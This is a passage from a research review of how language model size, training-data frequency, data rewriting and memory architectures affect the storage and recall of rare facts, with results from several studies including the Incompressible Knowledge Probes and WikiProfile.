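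The bands are relative to each field, so a prominent researcher and a popular film can both be in the head band even though the researcher is mentioned far less often. GPT-4 got 59% of head questions about films right but only 16% of those about academic research.

Accuracy was also low for some very famous subjects. GPT-4 scored just 46% on the most popular tenth of head questions. One likely reason is that many facts about famous subjects are rare, such as the date a Carrie Underwood album went Gold.

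### A formula for size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked each model to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Each of six fields had four topics, ranging from broad to narrow. The broadest was energy, with 8.6 million works in the research catalog OpenAlex, and the narrowest was school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

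Software compared each reference's title, authors, year, publisher or journal, and identifier with online catalogs. Matching details raised the score and contradictions lowered it. The researchers multiplied the result by a rating of how relevant the reference was to the topic, which gave a quality score between 0 and 1. The main analysis covers 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. All 16 are dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token. With 24 topics each, they provide 384 scores, to which the researchers fitted this formula:

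quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

- P is the model's number of parameters, in billions.
- S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text.
- α = 1.48 is the weight on size. The logarithms are to base 10, so a model ten times larger adds 1.48 to the sum in parentheses.
- β = 0.46 is the weight on frequency. A topic with ten times as many works adds 0.46.
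- γ = −5.19 is a constant that sets the overall level.
- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives 0.5.

The S-shape comes from a rough theory of how models store facts. In this theory, a model represents each concept as a direction in an internal space. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap and the concepts interfere with each other. In a space with N dimensions, the typical overlap between two random directions is about 1/√N, so larger models have less interference. Seeing a concept more often in training strengthens its signal, and the model can recall the concept when that signal is stronger than the interference. If the signal and the interference both follow power laws, the logarithm of their ratio is a weighted sum of log P and log S, as in the formula. Smith and colleagues note that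 their data fit this theory but don't rule out others.

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in the 384 scores (R² = 0.60). Size alone accounts for 42%, and frequency adds 18 points. The reported R² within single families is higher, from 0.74 to 0.94, but those fits use only three to six models each, apparently with one average score per model. Averaging over topics removes much of the scatter, so these figures aren't directly comparable with 0.60.

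Here are the scores that the formula predicts for three model sizes:

| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Gap | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Under the formula, the accuracy gap between common and rare topics first widens as models grow, because common topics improve sooner. It narrows only once common topics approach the top of the curve and rare ones catch up. This could explain why larger models helped mostly on popular subjects in PopQA, while later gains extended to rarer ones.

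Smith and colleagues divide the curve into three parts:

- **The floor.** The smallest models produce text that looks like a reference but recall almost nothing. Llama 3.2 1B listed the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, in eight of its nine references on political science, with different years. Qwen3 8B used an author named Smith in all 24 topics.
- **The ramp.** In the middle, recall improves steadily with size and frequency. The software fully verified 30% of references from Llama 3.1 8B, 63% from the 70B version and 72% from the 405B version. Many of the others were real papers with a wrong detail.
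- **The ceiling.** Near the top, common topics have little room to improve. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that is outside the main analysis, scored 0.90 on climate change. But it scored only 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout, so a model near the ceiling on one topic can be far below it on another.

### What rarity costs

Straight-line fits give a simpler estimate of how much rarity lowers quality. In the Llama family, quality rises by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Across all four families, it rises by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in a topic's number of works. Quality is therefore about 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 lower for a topic that is 1,000 times rarer. Dividing 0.24 by 0.22 gives 1.09 tenfold reductions in model size, or a factor of about 12. By this estimate, asking about a topic 1,000 times rarer lowers quality about as much as using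 a Llama model with one-twelfth as many parameters.

This estimate mixes slopes from two different fits. Estimating both effects together with the S-shaped formula gives 3 × 0.46 / 1.48 = 0.93 tenfold reductions in model size, or a model about 8.6 times smaller, so a factor of roughly ten is a fair summary. The straight-line slopes also apply only to the steep middle of the curve, which flattens at both ends.

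A larger uncertainty is whether S measures how often a fact appears in training. A topic with more papers has more facts to learn as well as more repetition of each fact, and the formula can't separate the two. The task also lets a model choose which references to list. On a broad topic it can list ten famous papers, but the topic with 32 works may have hardly any famous ones. The 0.08 figure is therefore the effect of asking about a less-studied topic, which may differ from the effect of mentioning a single fact less often.

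Citation counts provide some evidence within topics. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those that the 405B version recalled correctly. The larger model recalled less famous papers, as the theory predicts.

Smith also co-founded the company whose software graded the references. The other authors organized a check against human reviewers, who agreed with the software on 94% of ratings. All of the software's errors were failures to confirm real papers, so the grading is unlikely to have inflated the scores. A more important limit is that the study covers only references in English, so the constants may not hold for other languages or for other kinds of facts, such as birthplaces and film directors.

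### Rewriting rare documents

If only a few documents mention a village, a developer can't collect thousands more, and training on the same few repeatedly works poorly. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on the same set of documents 100 times. Its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although it did not get worse at predicting the documents' text. In the main experiments, recall improved briefly for facts about common entities but hardly improved for facts about rare ones.

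Training on varied rewrites works much better. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step method developed at Meta. A language model first generates ways to study a document, such as putting the events on a timeline, linking them to related facts or writing quiz questions. It then applies each idea separately to the document, which produces many different texts that contain the same facts. The developer trains a model on these texts.

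Their first experiment used 3,449 SimpleQA questions with answers in Wikipedia. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the relevant articles in several ways, with about 4 billion words of generated text for each rewriting method:

| Training on the relevant articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeating the articles | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
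| Active Reading | 66% |

Lin and colleagues think that variety matters more to Active Reading's advantage than coverage of the answers, since its texts overlapped less with each other. Paraphrases soon became repetitive, and generating more of them stopped helping. In a sample of 100 questions, the generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts than the Active Reading texts did, so better coverage doesn't explain the advantage.

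The researchers reached 66% by training only on articles that they knew contained the answers, so the figure isn't a realistic estimate of how well the method would work for a general model. When they added other Wikipedia articles to the training set, accuracy on the same questions dropped substantially, even though the enlarged set was less than 2% of Wikipedia. They largely fixed this by raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, and by mixing in much more ordinary training text.

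They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, which produced a trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article on average. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four passes through this text and an equal amount of ordinary text, and gave no extra weight to the articles behind the SimpleQA questions.

| Model | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% |
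| The same model after Active Reading | 23.5% | 31.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.1% | 41.5% | 82.7% |

On SimpleQA, the small model gained 16 points and overtook a model about 50 times its size. It gained only two to four points on the other tests, which ask about better-known facts. This is fairly strong evidence that rewriting helps most with obscure facts. But all the rewritten facts came from Wikipedia, which is well represented in the training text of most models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for a fact from a single local website.

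Others have adopted the method for specialist subjects. *EVE* (2026), which presents a language model system for Earth observation, uses it to generate training documents. Leading AI companies publish little about their training text, so it's unclear how much rewriting has contributed to the recent gains on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience.

*PretrainRL* (2026) takes a different approach, identifying wrong answers that a model gives too readily to a type of question, such as a common profession for any obscure person. It then trains the model to prefer the correct but rarer answers. The method improved models more when researchers applied it before post-training than after, which suggests that developers should correct errors about rare facts early.

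### Separate memory for rare facts

Rewriting gives a rare fact more updates during training. Developers can also protect the few updates it gets by storing rare facts in parameters that unrelated text doesn't change. This could be especially useful for small models. In preliminary experiments, Chan and colleagues found that models with 163 million parameters couldn't reliably learn rare facts from natural text alone.

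*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from Apple that combines a small "anchor" model, which is always active, with a much larger memory bank that holds blocks of parameters for different subjects. To build the bank, the researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents by similarity into 16 groups, then repeatedly split each group into 16 until they had four levels, with 65,536 groups at the lowest. A group can have its own block of parameters in the bank.

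When a document or question arrives, the system finds the closest group at each level and adds the matching blocks to the anchor model. These blocks are usually about a tenth of the anchor's size. During training, only the anchor and the selected blocks change. A chemistry block therefore gets its updates mostly from chemistry documents, and text about football can't overwrite it.

Pouransari and colleagues tested how well models recalled the chemical elements' atomic numbers, sorting the elements by how often they appear in the training text. For the rarest fifth, a model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right without a memory bank and 83% with one. When the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank for a model with 410 million parameters, its accuracy across the elements fell from 70% to 20%, so the facts seemed to be stored in that part of the bank, as expected.

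The atomic-number test gave a dramatic result, but it covers only about 120 facts. An ordinary Llama 3.2 1B model scored 97% across all the elements, and adding memory to it made no difference. For facts like these, better training text can evidently achieve the same result as added memory.

The gains on broader tests were smaller. Across seven tests that require specific knowledge, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 49.7% to 54.9%. Some of this gain came from extra training and a slightly larger model, since the score reached 51.3% with an equally large block of memory that was the same for every question. Selecting memory by subject added the other 3.6 points, and it added 4.1 and 4.6 points for two smaller models. The memory bank for the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 21 billion parameters, but most of them can stay in slower storage until needed.

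The Chinese company DeepSeek has developed a different kind of memory called Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Engram uses the last few tokens of the text to look up stored values in a large table. For example, the end of a multi-word name could directly retrieve information about the person, so the model wouldn't have to piece the name together over several layers of computation. The model then gives little weight to the retrieved values if they don't fit the context.

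Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram to one without it that had the same total size and used the same amount of computation. Engram raised the score by 3.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and by 5.0 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Neither test sorts questions by rarity, and the larger gain on reasoning suggests that much of the benefit comes from freeing the rest of the model for other work. Engram is promising for rare facts mainly because its table can grow beyond the main processors' memory with little loss of speed. Moving a 100-billion-parameter table out of that memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

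## Model size and the number of facts stored

Larger models know more rare facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones know at most slightly more rare facts than older ones of the same size, although developers have learned to get far more reasoning ability out of a model of a given size. The slow progress on facts reflects how developers have trained their models, and there is good evidence that a model of a given size could store more.

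### Why facts take up space

A model can learn one procedure for addition and apply it to numbers it has never seen, but it has to store the year a particular university opened because no procedure can produce it. Picking out one of n equally likely possibilities takes at least log₂(n) bits, so a year between 1500 and 2025 takes log₂(525), or about 9 bits. If the model has learned that nearly all similar universities opened after 1900, it needs only about 7 bits, but general patterns like this cannot bring the number near zero.

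Models often use more space than they need to store facts. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained small models on a commercial table of 10 million companies, with fields such as founding date and legal representative. Models trained on the same facts in both directions, such as the representative of a company and the company of a representative, memorized about as little as models trained on the two directions for different companies, so they seemed to store each fact twice. The same happened when a model learned the longitudes of two companies and the difference between them, which it could have calculated. Only closely matched fields, such as a company's type and the code for that type, shared space.

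### How many facts fit in a model

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured capacity with invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the training text contained. (Bojie Li, who wrote *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, is a different person.) Each invented person had a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun. A birth date, chosen from 67,200 possibilities, carried 16 bits, and an employer, chosen from 263, carried 8. The six attributes together carried 47.6 bits per person. The biographies also gave the city where the person worked, but the employer determined it, so it added no bits per person.

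The researchers wrote these facts out as short biographies with varied wording. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on sets of 10,000 to 10 million people. They then used the probabilities each model gave to the correct names and facts to calculate how many bits it must have stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of all sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, they could store about 1 bit per parameter.

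The 2-bit figure held even for models without feed-forward layers, where earlier work had located most factual associations. But with only 100 appearances per fact, removing those layers cut capacity by more than a third. Evidently, other parts of the network can also store facts but need more repetition.

*How much can language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter. To separate memorizing from learning general patterns, the researchers trained GPT-style models on random sequences, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorizing them. Part of the difference from Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits is probably that they count only the facts, although their models also had to learn the English sentences around them.

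Lu and colleagues measured a model's capacity in whole facts instead of bits, defining it as the largest set of facts the model could learn with at least 95% recalled exactly. They found that capacity grew in proportion to model size. From this trend, they estimated that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize all of Wikidata, which then held about 15 billion facts. Their largest model had half a billion parameters, so the estimate is an extrapolation of about 2,000-fold and only a rough guide.

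The estimate is about 67 parameters per fact, while a founding year would need fewer than five at 2 bits per parameter. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because many Wikidata facts have longer answers than a year, and both the 95% requirement and the smaller number of repetitions increase the number of parameters needed.

### From bits to parameters

Suppose a developer wants a model to know five facts about each of 100 million obscure people, places and works, and each fact takes 10 bits. That is 5 billion bits. The number of parameters required depends heavily on how the facts appear in training:

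| Training conditions | Capacity | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 bits per parameter | 2.5 billion |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 bit per parameter | 5 billion |
| 100 times, mixed with seven times as much junk text | about 0.05 bits per parameter | 100 billion |
| 100 passes, using the estimate from Lu and colleagues | one fact per 67 parameters | 33 billion |

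The third row uses another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which adding junk text cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. The loss was much smaller when the useful facts appeared more often, falling to a factor of 1.3 with 1,000 appearances. It also fell to a factor of 2 when the researchers put a special token at the start of each useful passage, much as a web address might mark a Wikipedia article.

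By the 2-bit estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than the content of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Real models of that size still get most obscure Wikipedia facts wrong. The likely reason is that a long-tail fact appears only a handful of times among trillions of tokens about other things, which is less favorable than any condition in the table. Lu and colleagues found that models could hardly memorize facts accurately with fewer than about 35 passes.

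*Cram Less to Fit More* (2026) shows that when the training text contains more information than a model can hold, the model recalls fewer facts than would fit. The paper also reports a larger shortfall when a few facts are very common and most are rare, as in real text. The proposed remedy is to train on fewer facts and, as Talwar explained in a talk on the work, to even out how often they appear. Evening out the frequencies should help a model learn the rare facts that stay in the training set, but it can't learn the ones that developers leave out.

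### A test of obscure facts on 93 open models

Laboratory models trained on invented people can't show how knowledge grows with size in real ones. Li studied this with the *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a closed-book test of 1,400 questions that came out in April 2026 and that Li later revised. It has seven tiers of 200 questions each. The questions came from four sources:

- **GPT-5** wrote 401 questions. About 82% of the questions it generated fell into the two easiest tiers, even when Li asked for harder ones, presumably because a model can't write reliable questions about facts it doesn't know.
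- **Wikidata** supplied 557, many of them about the founding years of universities, museums, journals and towns.
- **Catalogs of research papers** supplied 345. Each question names a computer scientist and asks for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author linked to their work.
- **Manual and other additions** supplied the remaining 97.

Li dropped questions that a model could answer by calculation and researchers with very common names. Li also excluded machine learning researchers, because AI developers' training text covers them unusually well. A later check found 89 more questions with ambiguous names or wrong answers, and removing them left 1,311.

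Six reference models set the tiers. The first is Qwen 2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, the fifth is Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion, and the sixth is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is unknown. Each question goes in the tier of the first model to answer it correctly, and the hardest tier contains the questions that all six missed. Li removed questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, about 15% of the total.

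In the revised version, wrong answers and refusals both score zero, and a model's accuracy is the average over the seven tiers. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size. This log-linear fit accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91).

The slope depends heavily on the design of the test. If each reference model answered exactly the questions in its own tier and easier tiers, Qwen 2.5 0.5B would score one seventh, or 14%, and Kimi K2.5 five sevenths, or 71%. That is 57 points across a 2,000-fold difference in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the slope that Li found. It is more informative that so many other models, from 19 developers, fall close to the same line.

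Li estimated each model's size from its accuracy, using a line fitted to the other 92 models. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of models and within a factor of three for 86%. Llama 3.1 70B scored like a typical model more than three times its size. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scored like a typical model with 18 billion, possibly because it often refuses to answer.

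In the same probes, models did about equally well on the names (30%) and founding years (26%) of places and institutions with little Wikipedia coverage. For the most prominent ones, they identified 73% of names but only 47% of years. Texts about a famous bridge, for example, nearly always give its name but rarely say when it opened. The number of texts that state a fact seems to matter more than the fame of its subject, which fits the document counts from Kandpal and colleagues.

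### Total and active parameters

Many recent large models use mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router network picks a few of them for each token. The total parameters include every expert, while the active parameters are only those the model uses for a given token. Running the model therefore takes much less computation than if every parameter were active.

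For the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's sample, total size accounts for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active size for 41%. This makes sense if facts are spread across the experts. A question about a Peruvian village might use one set of experts and a question about a Danish composer another, so parameters that are idle for the first question can hold the answer to the second. Idle parameters don't help with reasoning in the same way, because a hard proof needs a lot of computation on each token and they add none.

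However, the comparison exaggerates the difference between active and total parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) re-ran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and pointed out that most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters. This narrow range lowers the share of variation that active size can explain. When they compared the typical error in predicting a model's size, active parameters were only about 13% worse than total parameters.

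The controlled experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li is better evidence. Their models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token, yet ordinary models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge. Developers can therefore add storage for rare facts without adding much computation per answer, although the extra parameters still take up memory.

### The Densing Law

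The case for expecting small models to catch up comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024). *Densing Law of LLMs* defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

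To estimate effective sizes, the researchers trained reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters. They fitted one curve relating size to the loss on correct answers and a second relating that loss to test scores. They could then invert both curves to convert any model's score into an effective size. They applied this method to 29 open models, using five tests of academic knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

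The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Llama 1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. In one comparison, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched or beat Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier. Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to larger and better training datasets. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for Llama 1.

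The exact rate is doubtful. The reference models were far smaller than most of the models being measured, so Xiao and colleagues had to extrapolate the curves a long way. They also warn that some developers' training text may have contained test questions. Their own group makes MiniCPM, a line of small models that are among the densest in the study. Sturb and LawrenceC consider the result suspicious, in part because the study does not control for some obvious confounders. Still, small models have almost certainly become much better at reasoning.

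### Knowledge at a fixed size

If rare facts followed the Densing Law, a new model would know as much as an older one several times its size. Li tested this on 100 open models with known sizes and release dates, using the formula:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

- N is the total number of parameters, in billions.
- β₁ is the gain from a tenfold increase in size, about 0.149 in this sample.
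- β₂ is the monthly change in accuracy among models of the same size.

Li used a doubling time of 3.5 months for the Densing Law. Each doubling of effective size should add 0.149 × log₁₀(2), or about 0.045, so β₂ should be about 0.0129, or 15 points a year. The measured value was 0.0013, or 1.6 points a year, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033.

The interval includes zero but also allows for modest progress. The measured rate is equivalent to making a model about 1.3 times larger each year, and the top of the interval is equivalent to making it about 1.8 times larger. The Densing Law implies about 11 times. So knowledge per parameter may be improving slowly, but at far less than the rate the Densing Law implies.

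Li also compared the probes with scores that developers had published on other tests, again adjusting for model size:

| Test | Open models | Change per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 25 | +0.82 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 30 | +0.58 |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | 93 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | +0.03 |

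This comparison is more convincing than the one with the Densing Law because it doesn't depend on a disputed doubling time. At a fixed model size, scores on tests that require reasoning rose quickly, while scores on obscure facts barely moved. The SimpleQA result is consistent with the probes, but ten models are too few to be strong evidence. MMLU falls in between, because it tests a lot of knowledge, but mostly knowledge that textbooks repeat many times, and its questions are multiple choice.

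### Checks and objections

Li was the sole author of the study and released it without outside review. In a reply to Sturb and LawrenceC, Li wrote that AI agents had generated the paper, code, questions and website in about four days. This would be a good reason to discount the results if nobody else had checked them.

Sturb and LawrenceC reproduced the analysis from Li's code and found two serious problems. The original scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, and the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess often. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers.

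Correcting both problems greatly changed the size estimates for closed models. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised method, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, gives 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li conceded in the reply that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models."

The result about time held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the fit with adjustments for each developer and model family, without thinking variants, without the open reference models, and with both ways of scoring. The monthly change always stayed within 0.004 of zero. Li's first version gave −0.0010, so even the direction of the trend is uncertain, but no version comes close to 0.0129. Because these fits reanalyze the same answers, a test with new questions would be stronger evidence. Stanford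 AIMS Lab now provides the responses to individual questions on its *IKP* page, which makes further checks easier.

Refusals are a more serious concern, because newer models could store more facts than older ones without scoring higher if they decline more questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on the probes, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Sonnet 4 is unlikely to store 30% fewer facts than its predecessor, but it declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, up from 15% for 3.7 Sonnet.

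Those are closed models, so they aren't part of the time trend, but some open models may have changed in the same way. Refusals could easily hide a gain of a few points. But to hide the full gain that the Densing Law implies, refusals would have to lower accuracy by about 38 points by June 2026, on average across all open models, which is very unlikely.

Using reference models to select questions could also hide some progress. Li removed questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. Some of these were flawed, but others may have covered facts that a small model had learned because it was trained well. Removing those would make size seem to matter more than it does. Sturb and LawrenceC's fit without the reference models doesn't settle this, because it still uses the questions selected with those models.

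The comparison with the Densing Law is also inexact, because the law describes the densest model at each date, while Li's coefficient describes the average model. If one developer found a way to store far more facts and the others didn't copy it, the average would hardly change.

Lin and colleagues used a method called Active Reading to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's SimpleQA score above that of a model 50 times its size. Its scores on better-known facts also rose slightly, which suggests that ordinary models of this size have room for more facts, since a full model would have lost other knowledge. The wide scatter around Li's line also suggests that models of equal size can differ a lot in what they store.

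Li interprets the flat trend as evidence that factual knowledge can't be compressed. Storing a founding year does take a minimum number of bits, but this limits progress only when a model is nearly full, and most models probably aren't. A better explanation is that developers have mostly improved training for reasoning, programming and common knowledge, and few have tried to teach small models more rare facts. If more of them tried, the trend could change quickly.

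The trend also can't explain the recent gains by leading closed models on AA-Omniscience, because the developers haven't published the models' sizes. They may have made the models larger, trained them better on rare facts, or improved their recall through thinking. Li's probes can't separate these causes without the sizes.

### Small models that reason well

A small model can match an older, larger one on reasoning and still know much less about obscure subjects. Under Li's fit, a 7-billion-parameter model from mid-2026 would score about 11 points lower on the probes than a 70-billion-parameter model from late 2023 that reasons equally well. Its smaller size lowers its score by about 15 points, and nearly three years of progress raise it by about 4. At the top of the interval for the time trend, the gap would still be about 4 points. Comparing the two models on mathematics or programming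 would not show a buyer this gap.

Compressing a model to fit on a phone or laptop can widen the gap. Developers often store each parameter with fewer bits after training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing parameters from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on stored facts, but reducing them to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. They tested models that were packed with facts, so ordinary models may lose less, and newer compression methods may do better.

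For recalling rare facts without search, a mixture-of-experts model with many total parameters is usually a better choice than a small dense model that takes the same compute to run. On a device with too little memory for the larger model, the practical options are a small model trained specifically on the relevant subjects or one that can look up facts.

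## Facts that are stored but not recalled

When a model misses a closed-book question, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. Storing more facts requires larger models or better training text, while fixing recall may require only better post-training or some thinking before the answer. The strongest models of 2025 had stored nearly all of the facts in a set drawn from Wikipedia, and most of their remaining errors were recall failures. But Wikipedia doesn't cover the rarest facts, and for those, storage still seems to be the main limit.

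### Separating storage from recall

Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google Research built a test called WikiProfile for *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. It has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and ten questions about each. One article reports that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The questions on this fact are:

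- Two encoding tasks. The model reads the article up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and completes the sentence after "along with bassist". In the other version, the same text leads into a question about the bassist's name.
- Four knowledge questions without the article. Two direct questions ask which bassist formed the band, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed. One question of each pair stays close to the article's wording and the other is conversational.
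- Multiple-choice versions of the four knowledge questions, with four options each.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without thinking and collected about 4.5 million answers. Each model answered every question eight times and passed if more than half of its answers were right, leaving out any that were not clearly right or wrong. They counted a fact as encoded, or stored, if the model passed at least one of two encoding tasks, which were always run without thinking. They counted it as known only if the model passed all four knowledge questions.

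This scoring mostly excludes refusals, which makes it useful for comparing generations. Unlike Li's probes, it doesn't automatically make a newer model look less knowledgeable for declining to answer more often.

### Results across models

The table gives results for nine of the models as percentages of all facts. The last column is direct recall (without thinking) divided by the share of facts stored.

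| Model | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled | Direct recall among stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65% |
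| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74% |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had stored 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all facts despite having stored them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these failures fell to 11% and 12%. These percentages come from the paper's detailed results and match the researchers' August 2026 blog post, but the paper's introduction gives 25–33% for the failures without thinking. The scores quoted earlier for both models are slightly higher because that scoring gives partly correct answers just over half credit.

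Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the share of facts stored barely changed, but the share stored and never recalled fell from 18% to 11%. Nearly all of the progress on these facts came from better recall. Better recall may also explain part of Gemini 3 Pro's large gain on SimpleQA Verified, although storage could matter more on those harder questions. In OpenAI's models, however, direct recall without thinking fell from 66% for GPT-4.1 to 62% for GPT-5 and 57% for GPT-5.2.

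In the Gemma 3 models, size evidently improved both storage and recall. From 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, and direct recall among stored facts rose from 6% to 47%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that size improves storage more than recall. The share of all facts that were stored but not recalled did rise, from 13% to 32%, but it could rise even as recall improved because the larger models had stored far more facts.

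### Rare facts

To compare rare and common facts, the researchers took the fifth of facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and the fifth from the most-viewed. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Most viewed | Least viewed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with the help of thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

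Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model directly recalled, about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. If the model had stored rare facts as reliably as popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%, so recall accounts for about 21 of the 24 points between popular and rare facts. The other leading models show the same pattern. In small models such as Gemma 3 4B, the difference in storage between popular and rare facts is much larger.

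The gap between rare and popular facts in Gemini 3 Pro's storage looks small partly because both storage rates are close to 100%. The model failed to store 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, so a rare fact was about eleven times as likely to be missing.

The test also makes recall look worse than many users would find it, because a model has to pass only one task for a fact to count as stored but must answer all four questions correctly for it to count as known. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 83% of the facts it had stored and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only 65%. Someone who asked only direct questions would find that GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of its stored facts, rather than 35%.

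### Questions asked in reverse

GPT-5's lower score on reverse questions is an example of the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes this as a failure to answer the valid inverse of a relation that the model learned in the forward direction. Swapping the names in a question doesn't always produce a valid inverse. For example, *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but other films could have too, so the reverse question in WikiProfile also names the director.

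When models could choose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues therefore describe the reversal curse as a recall problem. In their view, the models can recognize the association in both directions but can't produce the answer in one of them.

Another explanation is that a model given four films could recall where each one premiered and pick the match, which requires only the forward direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse and found evidence that models store the two directions as separate entries. Reversal worked only if training explicitly required the model to predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. This fits Lu and colleagues' earlier finding that models seem to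 use space twice for facts learned in both directions.

If so, some of the reverse failures in WikiProfile are storage failures, which the encoding tasks miss because they test only the forward direction. The problem is probably worse for rare facts, because a fact that appears in only three documents may be stated in the same order in all of them, while a famous fact appears in many texts that state it both ways.

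### Why thinking helps

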